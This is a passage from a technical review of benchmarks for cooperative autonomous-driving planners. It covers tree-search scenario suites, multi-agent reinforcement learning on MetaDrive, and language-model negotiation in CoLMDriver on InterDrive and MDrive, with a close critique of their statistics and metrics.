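| SC13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| SC14 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 6% | 17% | 25% | 47% |
| SC15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 11% |
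| Mean | 50% | 53% | 59% | 63% | 69% | 74% | 78% |

The mean rises steadily with more iterations, but few individual scenarios do. Six are at or near the maximum from 500 iterations onwards, and SC13 stays at the minimum. SC07, SC11 and SC12 account for about 60% of the rise in the mean. SC10 stops improving after 500 iterations, and SC08 gets worse with more search.

The sampling error helps to separate real changes from chance. If a planner succeeds with probability p, the standard error of its success rate over n runs is

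√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and 100 runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably within about 10 points of the measured one. SC02's drop from 49% to 41% could easily be chance. SC08's drop from 97% to 84% is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. Even a score of 100% in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

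### What the learned heuristic changed

The baseline draws new actions at random from the whole permitted range, which wastes much of the search on poor ones. Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner trained a neural network to guide this sampling. It takes a map of the road and the states of up to eight vehicles, and outputs a mixture of two or three bell curves over the promising actions for each vehicle. The search draws new actions from this mixture.

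They tried several ways of using the network. The next table shows the version with two bell curves that uses the network only for the first action of each plan. It leaves out the six scenarios in which both versions reach 100% at 8,000 iterations.

| Scenario | Baseline, 100 iterations | With network, 100 | Baseline, 8,000 | With network, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC02 | 49% | 76% | 95% | 100% |
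| SC07 | 18% | 32% | 97% | 38% |
| SC08 | 97% | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| SC10 | 34% | 70% | 67% | 94% |
| SC11 | 0% | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| SC12 | 2% | 28% | 97% | 78% |
| SC13 | 0% | 26% | 0% | 34% |
| SC14 | 0% | 6% | 47% | 12% |
| SC15 | 0% | 20% | 11% | 36% |
| Mean of all 15 | 50% | 67% | 78% | 79% |

With short searches, the network raises the mean by about 18 percentage points. At 8,000 iterations, the means with and without it are almost equal because large gains and losses in several scenarios cancel out. SC11 rises by 30 points and SC07 falls by 59. These changes are far too large to be chance, even though the versions with a network had only 50 runs per cell and a standard error of up to 7 points.

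One possible cause can be seen in SC07, where the merging car can go ahead of, between or behind the other two, and two bell curves may not cover all three options. Using three curves instead of two raised the success rate at 1,000 iterations from 40% to 84%, which fits this explanation. But with three curves the rate dropped to 42% at 8,000 iterations, so the number of curves can't be the whole explanation.

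The network learned from 85 baseline runs of each of the fifteen test scenarios, with random changes to positions, speeds, vehicle sizes and road width. These gains therefore show only that it helps in new versions of familiar situations. Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner didn't hold back any scenario to test their conclusion that the approach works in a variety of cases without retraining.

Counting iterations also leaves out the time the network takes, which is up to 5 milliseconds per use. This hardly matters if the planner uses the network once per decision, but in versions that use it throughout the tree, 1,000 uses could add 5 seconds.

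### Parallel search on the nine harder scenarios

Kurzer, Hörtnagl and Zöllner (2020), in *Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Domains*, used the suite to find the best way to divide the search among several processor threads. They ran each setting 50 times and left SC01 to SC06 out of the main comparison because a single thread already succeeded almost every time on those scenarios.

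In one approach, all threads work on the same tree and run several random simulations from each new action. Averaging their results brought no improvement, but keeping only the best result helped somewhat. In the other approach, each thread builds its own tree, and the results must be combined to choose one action, although no two trees contain exactly the same actions. The best method was a vote in which the best action from each tree is a candidate and similar candidates add to each other's support.

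At 100 iterations per thread, this vote roughly doubled the average success rate on the nine scenarios, from 13% with a single thread to about 25%. But the eight threads perform 800 iterations in total, and a single thread reached 31% with only 500. Parallel search can therefore shorten the wait for a plan, but it uses more computation.

Kurzer repeated the study in 2023 with a newer version of the planner, up to 64 threads and 250 runs per setting. The vote was again the best method, but this time averaging the simulations also beat a single thread at every setting, so the earlier negative result depended on the version of the planner. The effect again varied widely between scenarios. With 64 threads and 320 iterations, one setting of the vote raised the success rate by 61 points in SC15, the maze with eight cars, and lowered it by 26 points in SC11, the overtaking scenario.

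### Learned rewards on the six easy scenarios

A tree search needs a reward function that sets how much a collision, a wrong lane or a wrong speed counts. The group had spent many days tuning theirs by hand. In *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022) instead learned one from example drives, adjusting it until those drives scored better than the alternatives the planner found.

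They used only SC01 to SC06, with 50 example drives for each. Collisions are rare in these scenarios, so success rates could differ little, and they also measured how often cars reached their desired speed and lane. With the learned rewards, the share of runs in which cars reached their desired speed was about 46 percentage points higher, and the share in which they reached their desired lane was about 5 points lower. The more flexible of the two learned models had no more collisions than the hand-tuned one.

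The planner itself produced the example drives. The study therefore shows that the method can recover a driving style from examples, but not that it can learn to drive like a person, which was the study's motivation.

In 2023, Kurzer extended the test to scenarios SC01 to SC12 and examined collisions and invalid manoeuvres. The best learned model did slightly but significantly worse than the hand-tuned one at almost every search length. Most of the loss came from SC12, the narrow passage, where the success rate fell by 31 percentage points at 1,280 iterations. The six easy scenarios do not include SC12, so they could not have revealed this weakness.

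### Comparing variants and comparing planners

The suite works best for comparing two variants of one planner, tested at the same time and under the same rules. With 250 runs per cell, as in Kurzer's 2023 experiments, the standard error is at most about 3 percentage points, so moderate differences are visible in a single scenario.

Comparing results across years is much less reliable. The table shows the single-threaded baseline in three publications at similar search lengths.

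| Scenario | Heuristics study (2020), 100 iterations | Parallel study (2020), 100 iterations | Kurzer (2023), 80 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC07 | 18% | 13% | 68% |
| SC08 | 97% | 9% | 66% |
| SC10 | 34% | 28% | 97% |
| SC12 | 2% | 1% | 82% |

Kurzer warns that results may differ from earlier papers because the algorithm or set-up changed, or by chance. Chance can't explain a drop from 97% to 9% in SC08, so the planner or the scenario must have changed between the two 2020 studies while the labels stayed the same.

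Planner details that seem small can matter more than the ideas under study. In the 2023 version, resampling any action that a car can't physically carry out raised the mean success rate at 20 iterations from 12% to 62%. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because Kurzer had started counting undrivable actions and leaving the road as failures too.

Tuning nine settings automatically instead of by hand raised the mean by 45 points at 20 iterations and by 19 points at 1,280. Kurzer tuned on SC07 to SC15 and then tested on all fifteen scenarios, so the results for those nine scenarios may be too favourable. But at 20 iterations, the six scenarios he hadn't used for tuning improved even more, by 59 points on average, which suggests that the new settings are better in general.

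None of these experiments compares the planner with one from another group. *Tactical Cooperative Planning for Autonomous Vehicles using MCTS* also presents a cooperative tree search that works without messages, but tests it on its own merging scenarios. Success rates from different scenarios are weak evidence of which planner is better. Frese's suite is more useful for comparing planners because it was used to test four quite different algorithms on the same starting states.

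The success rate also does not measure progress, so a deadlock in front of the narrow passage in SC12 would count as a success. Of the example drives Kurzer generated for SC01 to SC12, only 61% reached both the desired lane and the desired speed, partly because some recordings were too short.

The scenarios also make planning easier because the planner knows every car's exact position and, in SC07, controls all three cars. *Cooperative Trajectory Planning in Uncertain Environments With Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Stegmaier, Kurzer and Zollner, 2022) addresses uncertain information separately. The planner's code is public as ProSeCo Planning, so other researchers can run their own planners on the scenarios. They would need to add a measure of progress and put the same effort into tuning each planner.

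## Comparing learned driving policies in continuous traffic

A learned planner, usually called a policy, is typically a neural network that turns what a vehicle observes into an action. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives rewards, such as points for progress and penalties for crashes, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many vehicles learn this way at once, often sharing one network. This is harder because the behavior of the vehicles around each learner changes as they learn too. A common remedy is to add a second network, the critic, which uses information about all the vehicles during training to estimate how good a situation is. After training, each vehicle acts only on its own observations.

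Learned driving policies need a lot of training. A policy that trains for a million steps on fifteen cases of 100 steps each would drive every case about 670 times and could memorise them. Short cases also leave out effects that take minutes to develop, such as a queue growing back from a merge. Researchers therefore use environments where traffic keeps flowing and each car keeps meeting new combinations of neighbours.

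They also have to decide whose reward a vehicle should pursue. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, argue that vehicles become aggressive if they learn only from their own reward, and may sacrifice themselves unreasonably if they learn from the sum of everyone's. Their method, CoPO, mixes a vehicle's own reward r with the average reward r_N of the vehicles around it:

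r_C = cos(φ) · r + sin(φ) · r_N

At φ = 0° the vehicle optimises only its own reward, and at 90° only its neighbourhood's reward. CoPO adjusts φ during training to raise the average reward of all vehicles.

### From the Flow benchmarks to MetaDrive and SMARTS

*Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh et al., 2018) released the Flow benchmarks, an early set of shared tasks in which CAVs drive among simulated human drivers. In the merge task, cars joining from an on-ramp set off stop-and-go waves on the motorway, which the CAVs learn to dampen. In the bottleneck task, the road loses lanes and the CAVs learn to regulate the traffic so that more vehicles get through. Success in both tasks depends on the traffic as a whole rather than on any single car's arrival.

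Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, later had each CAV make its own decisions on a scaled model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes become two and then one. The "highway bottleneck" in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) narrows in the same way, but its wider sections are only 100 metres long. Each CAV observes its own speed and distance to the next merge, along with the nearest following CAV and human-driven car in the lane about to join its own. No vehicle may change lanes, so a policy can control only when each CAV reaches the merge. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would perform at bottlenecks where vehicles also choose a lane.

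Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, present a simulator in which every car on a map can run a learned policy that controls steering, acceleration and braking directly. Its fixed multi-vehicle maps are:

| Map | Layout | Vehicles at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Four arms, two lanes | 40 |
| Intersection | Four arms, two-way traffic, U-turns allowed | 30 |
| Tollgate | Narrow approach roads and a wide middle section with several gates | 40 |
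| Bottleneck | Road that narrows in the middle, so that vehicles have to yield | 20 |
| Parking lot | Eight parking spaces, reversing allowed | 10 |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each vehicle observes its own speed, heading and steering, its distance to the road edges, the next points on its route, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 72 directions, up to 50 metres away. A vehicle succeeds if it reaches its destination, and fails if it crashes or leaves the road. At the tollgate, it must also stop inside a gate for 3 seconds, and fails if it leaves sooner.

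*Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Alban, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMARTS 2.0. Its suite has one group of tasks for turning at intersections and another for following a vehicle without knowing where it is going. It has no bottleneck task, and merging appears only as a manoeuvre the lead vehicle may make. The planners receive a simulated sensor view that omits anything hidden behind other objects. The simulator supports messages between vehicles, but scenarios that require them remain future work. The number of vehicles varies between scenarios, and Alban and colleagues list neither the counts nor the time limits.

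SMARTS has no success rate. At intersections, the score is

S = 0.1 · progress + 0.45 · rule compliance + 0.15 · humanness + 0.3 · time efficiency

where each part runs from 0 to 1, and humanness combines comfort with keeping to the lane centre. Four planners scored between 0.562 and 0.598, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights. AID, which combines learned prediction with a path planner, came first, and VCR, which filters possible paths with a neural network, came second. If progress and time efficiency swapped weights, VCR would lead by 0.74 to 0.73.

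### Replacing cars that finish

MetaDrive starts a new vehicle as soon as another one finishes or fails, which keeps the traffic dense. One episode of a bottleneck test with "20 vehicles" may therefore include 100 or more trips. SMARTS measures each vehicle's final distance from a single goal, which suits separate trips better than a continuous stream.

With replacement, the success rate is the share of trips that succeed, and the number of trips depends on the policy. Suppose a test keeps 20 cars on the road for 1,000 steps, and 10% of trips fail under each of two policies. Trips take 250 steps under the first policy, which gives 80 trips, with 72 arrivals and 8 failures. They take 500 steps under the second, which gives 40 trips, with 36 arrivals and 4 failures. Both policies have a success rate of 90%, although the first gets twice as many cars through.

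This success rate isn't comparable with one that requires every vehicle in a run to succeed, as in the tests of CoopDistill. If each trip has an independent 10% chance of failing, only about 1.5% of runs with 40 trips would have no failures.

Replacing vehicles also hides some of the harm a crash does. MetaDrive recycles vehicles whose trips have ended, so a crash in the narrow lane doesn't block it for the rest of the episode. On a real road, a collision there could stop all the traffic behind it.

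### COIN on three MetaDrive maps

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, compared seven learning methods on MetaDrive's intersection, roundabout and bottleneck:

- IPPO and ITD3 train each vehicle on its own reward, using two different learning algorithms, PPO and TD3.
- CPPO and MFPO add a critic with information about other vehicles to PPO.
- CoPO mixes a vehicle's own reward with its neighbours', as described above.
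- TraCo estimates how much each vehicle contributes to the results of others within 40 metres.
- COIN, the new method, builds on TD3. Alongside a critic for the vehicle's own reward, it has one for the average reward of all active vehicles.

COIN's second critic estimates the group's future reward twice, once with a vehicle's action and once without it. The difference measures what the vehicle contributed, so the vehicle gets no credit for a good result the others would have achieved anyway.

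Zhang and colleagues trained each method eight times with different random seeds and tested every trained policy in 20 episodes. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Intersection, 30 vehicles | Roundabout, 40 vehicles | Bottleneck, 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 70.0 (15.2) | 67.0 (9.6) | 71.5 (12.5) |
| MFPO | 70.0 (16.5) | 67.0 (9.6) | 66.7 (12.4) |
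| CPPO | 65.7 (13.3) | 71.6 (8.0) | 70.1 (9.5) |
| CoPO | 75.2 (13.0) | 69.0 (12.2) | 70.6 (11.2) |
| ITD3 | 72.7 (9.1) | 81.1 (7.7) | 87.9 (5.7) |
| TraCo | 73.1 (9.1) | 72.1 (6.2) | 86.4 (12.9) |
| COIN | 88.8 (10.1) | 90.7 (4.8) | 96.3 (3.1) |

COIN has the highest success rate on every map, but cooperation doesn't explain all of its lead. At the bottleneck, ITD3 beats IPPO by 16 points, although both train each vehicle only for itself. COIN is 26 points ahead of CoPO there, but only 8 ahead of ITD3, which uses the same underlying algorithm as COIN. The intersection results are better evidence for the cooperative critic, because ITD3 is hardly better than IPPO there and COIN beats ITD3 by 16 points. When Zhang and colleagues removed both parts of the critic that model interactions between vehicles, COIN's success rate at the intersection fell to 67.6%, below ITD3's.

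They also report the number of failures per episode, and the number of arrivals minus the number of failures. If each failed vehicle counts once, adding the two gives the average number of arrivals:

| Map | ITD3: arrived | ITD3: failed | COIN: arrived | COIN: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 97 | 37 | 75 | 7 |
| Roundabout | 82 | 17 | 89 | 9 |
| Bottleneck | 98 | 14 | 101 | 4 |

At the intersection, ITD3 gets 22 more cars through than COIN but has five times as many failures, an increase of 30. Few people would accept that trade, but the success rates alone don't show it. At the bottleneck, the two methods get about the same number of cars through, so COIN's advantage is almost entirely in safety.

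Some vehicles do not arrive, collide or leave the road before a test ends. At the roundabout, IPPO's rates for these three outcomes add up to 85%, so about 15% of its vehicles were probably stuck or still driving when time ran out. With COIN, that share is below 1%.

Zhang and colleagues name several limits. COIN sets steering and throttle without explicit constraints from vehicle dynamics, so it may drive abruptly or stray from the lane. Its reward leaves out comfort. They tested it in dense traffic on small maps, not on a city-wide network, and the evidence comes almost entirely from simulation. In their physical demonstration, eight small wheeled robots drove through a mock intersection along paths the trained policy had generated.

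### Slowing cars upstream of a freeway bottleneck

A learned policy can also serve as the baseline for another kind of planner. *World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a three-lane freeway where one lane ends. In the tests, 2,800 vehicles arrive per hour and 60% are CAVs. The CAVs follow a policy that was trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and stays fixed during the tests.

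The intervention briefly overrides the speed of a few CAVs. In one plan, a CAV in a through lane has a target speed of 18 m/s for the first 120 seconds. A second CAV, in the closing lane, has a target speed of 22 m/s from 20 to 200 seconds. Both then return to the MAPPO policy.

To find such plans, the researchers used a traffic model that combines the IDM with learned corrections. They used it to predict the effects of many combinations of lanes, speeds and times, then ran the most promising ones in a full simulation. A plan passed if it clearly reduced total delay across 24 scenarios and added no more than 10 seconds to the average delay of any vehicle group, such as human-driven cars or cars from one lane. Of 500 plans chosen this way, 30% passed, compared with 2.6% of 1,500 random plans. The final set contained three plans.

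They measure delay as

J = Σ_t [ Σ_v max(0, 1 − v_v,t / v_lim) + N_wait,t ] · Δt

Here v_v,t is the speed of vehicle v at time t, v_lim is the speed limit, and N_wait,t is the number of vehicles waiting to enter the road. A car that drives at half the limit for 10 seconds adds 5 vehicle-seconds. Without N_wait, a policy could lower its score by keeping cars off the measured road.

| Method | Total delay per scenario (vehicle-seconds) | Change from MAPPO | Largest added delay for any group |
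|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO alone | 34,746 | | |
| Two CAVs hold a fixed speed | 30,896 | −11.1% | 4.1 s |
| Hand-written plan | 30,977 | −10.8% | 7.1 s |
| Searched plans | 29,790 | −14.3% | 6.2 s |

The 14.3% is the average reduction in delay over 192 new scenarios. Most of it doesn't require the search, since having two CAVs hold 20 m/s already reduces delay by 11.1%. More vehicles crossed the bottleneck within 15 minutes than under MAPPO alone in 155 of the 192 scenarios, and fewer did in 32. In 24 scenarios, more vehicles crossed but total delay rose, so neither flow nor delay can be used as a measure of the other.

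One scenario that Peng and colleagues examined in detail shows why such tests need long runs. In the first minute, the plan to slow the CAVs added 201 vehicle-seconds. By the end of the third minute, it had saved a net 124 vehicle-seconds, and by the end of the fifteenth, 15,021. In a one-minute test, the plan would have ranked below the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only one road layout, one traffic demand and one CAV share.

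### Training on the test map

Zhang and colleagues tested the policies with new random seeds but on the same maps used for training. A policy can learn where cars tend to appear on a particular map, or at which bend to slow down, and neither helps on another road. Kurzer's group had a similar problem because it trained and tested a network on the same scenarios.

COIN's test of generalisation changes the traffic but not the road. Without retraining, its success rate at the intersection stayed above 90% with fewer than 24 starting vehicles and fell to 84% with 36. It can cope with denser traffic than it trained in, but it might still fail at a different intersection.

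Li and colleagues tested how a single learning car handles unfamiliar roads in MetaDrive, which can generate new maps by joining road pieces at random. A car trained on one map did much worse on unseen maps. Training on more maps improved results on unseen maps until they matched the training results. Adding more generated maps didn't improve results on scenarios built from real roads, but adding real scenarios to the training set did.

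MetaDrive also has a multi-vehicle setting on generated maps. A suite's author could train on some of these and test on others.

### Rewards that double as metrics

In MetaDrive, a vehicle earns points for distance covered, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for arriving, and it loses 5 points for crashing or leaving the road. The main metrics are the rates of arriving, crashing and leaving the road, so the policies train on almost exactly what the test measures. This is reasonable when all the methods learn from the same rewards.

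The reward also determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a car can either enter a gap, with a 40% chance of arriving and a 60% chance of crashing, or wait until time runs out. With final rewards of 10 for arriving and −5 for crashing, entering earns an average of 0.4 · 10 − 0.6 · 5 = 1 point, and waiting earns 0. A policy that learns to enter has therefore optimized these rewards correctly, even though it crashes in most attempts.

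Differences in reward can determine which planner scores best on a single metric. In SMARTS, a learned baseline called Drive scored 0.917 for humanness at intersections, while the other three planners scored between 0.532 and 0.620. Alban and colleagues explain that Drive's reward encourages lane keeping, which the humanness measure also counts. But in the two example drives they show, Drive cut in during a right turn and drifted into the far right lane before completing a left turn.

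### Spread between training runs

Two training runs of the same method can produce very different driving policies, because chance affects both the network's starting values and the traffic it meets. Li and colleagues report success rates at MetaDrive's tollgate of 48.6% ± 32.8 for a method whose critic averages nearby vehicles' states, 79.7% ± 13.9 for CoPO and 74.7% ± 15.8 for independent learning. If the ± values are standard deviations over the eight seeds listed for the methods, the 5-point difference between CoPO and independent learning has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

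Zhang and colleagues don't state whether their standard deviations cover the eight training runs or all 160 test episodes. COIN's 13.6-point lead over CoPO at the intersection is 2.3 times its standard error if they cover the runs and about 10 times if they cover the episodes. The researchers also report paired tests with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴, which must come from comparing individual episodes. But 20 episodes with the same trained policy aren't independent evidence about the training method. The lead is probably real, since COIN comes first on all three maps, but it is less certain than those p-values suggest.

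The freeway study's 192 scenarios vary the traffic, but all use the same trained MAPPO policy. Another training run might produce a better or worse policy, which could change how much delay is left for the speed plans to remove.

### One map name, several tasks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, also used MetaDrive's intersection and parking lot, but with 8 and 5 vehicles, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 30 and 10. MAPPO reached a success rate of 97.7% at the intersection with 8 vehicles. CPPO, the most similar method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, reached 65.7% with 30. Because the vehicle counts differ, the gap between these rates does not by itself show that MAPPO is better, even though both were tested on the same map.

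With 8 vehicles, the test also has a ceiling effect. The best version of Lee and colleagues' own method, IWoL, reached 98.3%, less than a percentage point above MAPPO. With 48 vehicles, the version of IWoL that exchanges messages still reached 91.0%, while MAPPO fell to 33.5%.

Results are much more consistent when the vehicle counts match. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested independent PPO, the critic with averaged neighbours, and CoPO on the intersection, roundabout and bottleneck. The success rates in these nine pairs of results differ by at most 5 points. Counts can be inconsistent even within one paper, though. Zhang and colleagues give 20 vehicles for the bottleneck in their results but 15 in their description of the map.

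Li and colleagues, who used version 0.2.5 of the MetaDrive simulator, note that their results differ from those in the original CoPO paper because MetaDrive had been updated. Reproducing a result on one of these maps requires knowing the simulator version, the starting number of vehicles and the rule for replacing them.

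## Comparing sensor-to-control systems on InterDrive and MDrive

The policies tested on MetaDrive receive ready-made measurements, such as a car's own speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. An end-to-end system must turn camera images and lidar points into steering, throttle and braking. InterDrive and MDrive test such systems in the CARLA simulator, with several connected vehicles driving at once.

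### Sharing what a car sees and what it intends

A car can use a shared detection to slow down for a vehicle it can't see, but it knows whether that vehicle will wait only if the vehicle announces its intention. Vehicles can share what they see as raw sensor data, as a list of detected objects, or as features, the numbers a neural network computes from the data before it identifies any objects. CoDriving, a system released with the simulation platform V2Xverse, combines features from other vehicles or roadside units with its own and plans from the result.

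In CoLMDriver, which Liu and colleagues presented together with InterDrive, cars share intentions by negotiating in plain language about who gives way. Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler use of intentions on a public benchmark, where the system controlled one car and the surrounding cars announced what they would do but never changed their behaviour. CoLMDriver scored 81.5 on the long routes, against 73.2 for ReasonNet, a single-vehicle system, while both scored about 96 on the short ones. Differences between the two systems other than the messages may account for part of the gain.

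### InterDrive's ten scenario types

InterDrive runs on V2Xverse. Its scenarios are based on the US road safety agency's list of pre-crash situations, and the cars have largely overlapping routes so that conflicts arise.

| Group | Type | Vehicles under test | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Straight and straight | 2 | 4 |
| Crossing | Straight and left turn | 2 | 6 |
| Crossing | Opposite lanes | 3 or 4 | 4 |
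| Crossing | "Chaos" | 6 or 8 | 4 |
| Merging | Straight and right turn | 2 | 6 |
| Merging | Neighbouring lanes | 2 | 6 |
| Merging | Left turn and right turn | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Merging | Motorway ramp | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Lane changing | Right and straight | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Lane changing | Motorway | 6 to 8 | 4 |

In the lane-changing group, the cars start side by side and must cross one another's paths to reach their destinations. The suite has 92 tasks, which matches running each of the 46 routes once without other traffic and once with it. The added traffic consists of 50 vehicles, 50 pedestrians and 50 cyclists.

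Nearly half the routes have only two cars under test, and only eight have six or more. An average over the suite therefore depends much more on how two or three cars resolve a conflict than on how a large group does.

### Results by group

The baselines for CoLMDriver include four single-vehicle systems: VAD, UniAD, TCP and LMDrive, which drives with a language model. With these systems, each car runs its own copy and sends no messages. The rule-based method is a variant of CoLMDriver that sets the passing order by traffic rules instead of negotiation. The table gives driving scores, with success rates in brackets, for the runs without other traffic.

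| System | Crossing | Merging | Lane changing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 15.5 (0%) | 37.2 (5%) | 17.9 (0%) | 25.4 (2%) |
| UniAD | 37.2 (11%) | 42.5 (15%) | 12.2 (0%) | 35.2 (11%) |
| LMDrive | 44.7 (17%) | 60.9 (30%) | 28.0 (0%) | 48.8 (20%) |
| TCP | 77.6 (50%) | 82.2 (70%) | 43.5 (0%) | 73.7 (50%) |
| CoDriving | 66.3 (61%) | 96.2 (75%) | 36.6 (0%) | 74.1 (57%) |
| Rule-based | 80.1 (72%) | 94.4 (90%) | 34.4 (25%) | 78.4 (72%) |
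| CoLMDriver | 82.1 (72%) | 98.3 (92%) | 59.2 (50%) | 88.5 (80%) |

CoLMDriver has the highest driving score in every group, but its success rate is only slightly higher than the rule-based method's. The two are equal at crossings and almost equal in merging. In lane changing, CoLMDriver completes four routes (50%) and the rule-based method two (25%). Over the whole suite, CoLMDriver completes about 37 routes (80%) and the rule-based method about 33 (72%), a difference that could easily be chance.

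CoLMDriver's total also doesn't match its group results. Weighting the groups by their 18, 20 and 8 routes reproduces the other six systems' total driving scores exactly, but gives CoLMDriver 85.1 instead of 88.5. Its success rate comes to 77% instead of 80%, which would put it only about two routes ahead of the rule-based method.

No system does well at lane changing, and the systems fail in different ways. CoDriving's cars cover their whole routes but collide so often that their infraction score is 0.37. LMDrive's cars rarely hit anything but cover only 30% of their routes. Liu and colleagues saw LMDrive cars stop close together, each yielding to the other. The difficulty may come partly from the number of cars under test, which is six to eight on half the lane-changing routes, but on only four of the 18 crossing routes and none of the merging routes.

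Adding other traffic changes the ranking at crossings. The next table gives success rates.

| System | Crossing, no traffic | Crossing, with traffic | All, no traffic | All, with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 50% | 44% | 50% | 48% |
| CoDriving | 61% | 33% | 57% | 47% |
| Rule-based | 72% | 50% | 72% | 57% |
| CoLMDriver | 72% | 44% | 80% | 63% |

With background traffic, CoLMDriver succeeds at crossings no more often than TCP, which sends no messages, and TCP has the higher driving score there (76.3 against 63.1). Adding traffic lowers the cooperative systems' results most and hardly changes those of the single-vehicle systems. One reason is that traffic sometimes prevents the planned conflict, for instance by holding up one of the cars, which helps a system that would have handled the conflict badly.

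### How CoLMDriver's cars negotiate

Two processes run side by side in each car. A fast one detects objects, plans a short path and controls the car. A slower one decides on an intention, such as going straight and slowing down, which the fast process then follows. When no conflict is in sight, a model that reads both images and text supplies the intention. When the cars' planned paths conflict, they negotiate:

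1. **Form groups.** Cars within 70 metres broadcast their planned paths. The system links any two cars that may conflict, and all cars connected by such links form a group. If car A conflicts with B and B with C, all three negotiate together.
2. **Speak in turn.** A small language model in each car writes a message of at most 18 words. It states whether the car will speed up, slow down or stop, and what it would like the others to do.
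3. **Work out the result.** An evaluator, running on one of the cars, sorts each car's announced action into "stop", "slower", "keep" or "faster". Each car then plans the path that would follow from its action and broadcasts it.
4. **Score it.** A language model judges whether the cars agree. Fixed formulas use the planned paths to rate safety and efficiency.
5. **Repeat if necessary.** If a score is too low, the evaluator passes its criticism to the cars for another round. They negotiate for up to three rounds.

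In one merge with three cars, the plan from the first round was too slow. After the evaluator's criticism, the cars agreed on a faster plan that was still safe.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what each contributes. The cars succeeded on 13% of routes without negotiation, 65% with group negotiation but no evaluator feedback, and 80% with the complete system. The rule-based method reached 72%, so most of the benefit comes from having an agreed order, and negotiating in language improves on the rules only when an evaluator checks the result.

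The language models' instructions also include traffic rules, such as that merging cars should slow down for cars going straight and that left-turning cars should yield. In an ordinary crossing, negotiation should therefore often produce the same order as the rules, which may be why the two methods succeed equally often there. Negotiation can help more where the rules don't settle who goes first, as may happen when several cars change lanes at once.

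### What inference delay costs

InterDrive's standard runs don't count the time a language model takes to write each message, because the simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds and pauses until each system finishes computing.

When the simulation counted computing time, CoLMDriver's driving score on the merging routes fell by 6.6%, to just over 90. The loss is small because the fast process keeps steering and braking while the cars negotiate. Short messages also help, since a model takes longer to generate longer outputs. TCP improved slightly in the same test because it computes faster than the standard runs let it act.

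CoLMDriver does best on the merging routes, which have at most four cars. A delay may matter more in a lane change with eight cars, because more of them have to send messages in each round and a gap can close before they finish.

### Negotiating over several plans at once

In CoLMDriver, each car proposes one plan per round. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoLMIN* that this makes negotiations get stuck. If car A wants to turn left, car B wants to go straight, and each expects the other to yield, both may repeat their proposals.

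In their system, a language model instead writes several complete plans per round, each covering the actions, requests and replies of all the cars involved. An evaluator scores every plan, and the system keeps the best one from any round, so more rounds can't make the result worse, as they can when a single plan is revised. The negotiation ends when a plan's score reaches a threshold or the rounds run out. Between rounds, one module suggests improvements based on the latest scores, and another checks the whole negotiation for cars that keep repeating the same proposal.

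Huang and colleagues report a 13% higher success rate in lane changing, the group where CoLMDriver is weakest. If this means 13 percentage points on InterDrive's eight lane-changing routes, the gain would be one more successful route. The idea is plausible, but eight routes are too few to show that it works.

### MDrive's three parts

Coscoy and colleagues released MDrive in May 2026 to test shared perception and negotiation in the same suite. It has 225 scenarios: the 46 from InterDrive, 67 recreated drives in the V2XPnP part, and 112 in the Interaction part. Twelve of the Interaction scenarios are based on pre-crash situations, and the rest were generated.

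The table gives driving scores from *CoSel*, with success rates in brackets. *CoSel* tested only its own system on MDrive. The InterDrive scores for several systems differ from those in the previous tables, so they are comparable only within this table.

| System | Interaction | V2XPnP | InterDrive | Mean of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48.8 (27.1%) | 67.2 (66.3%) | 57.5 (23.3%) | 57.8 (38.9%) |
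| UniAD | 53.1 (31.1%) | 72.6 (68.5%) | 57.5 (26.4%) | 61.0 (42.0%) |
| LMDrive | 57.5 (29.1%) | 71.6 (69.6%) | 56.7 (27.1%) | 61.9 (41.9%) |
| TCP | 75.8 (55.3%) | 71.0 (58.7%) | 83.6 (67.8%) | 76.8 (60.6%) |
| CoSel's planner alone | 76.9 (65.6%) | 83.7 (71%) | 86.0 (78.8%) | 82.2 (72%) |
| CoLMDriver, rule-based | 66.7 (53.7%) | 77.9 (73.1%) | 83.8 (75.1%) | 76.1 (67.3%) |
| CoLMDriver | 67.9 (51.9%) | 78.3 (75.4%) | 85.3 (76.9%) | 77.2 (68.1%) |
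| CoDriving | 79.1 (70.5%) | 85.0 (82.8%) | 84.0 (66.1%) | 82.7 (73.2%) |
| CoSel | 80.5 (68.2%) | 87.3 (84.9%) | 89.6 (81.1%) | 85.8 (78.1%) |

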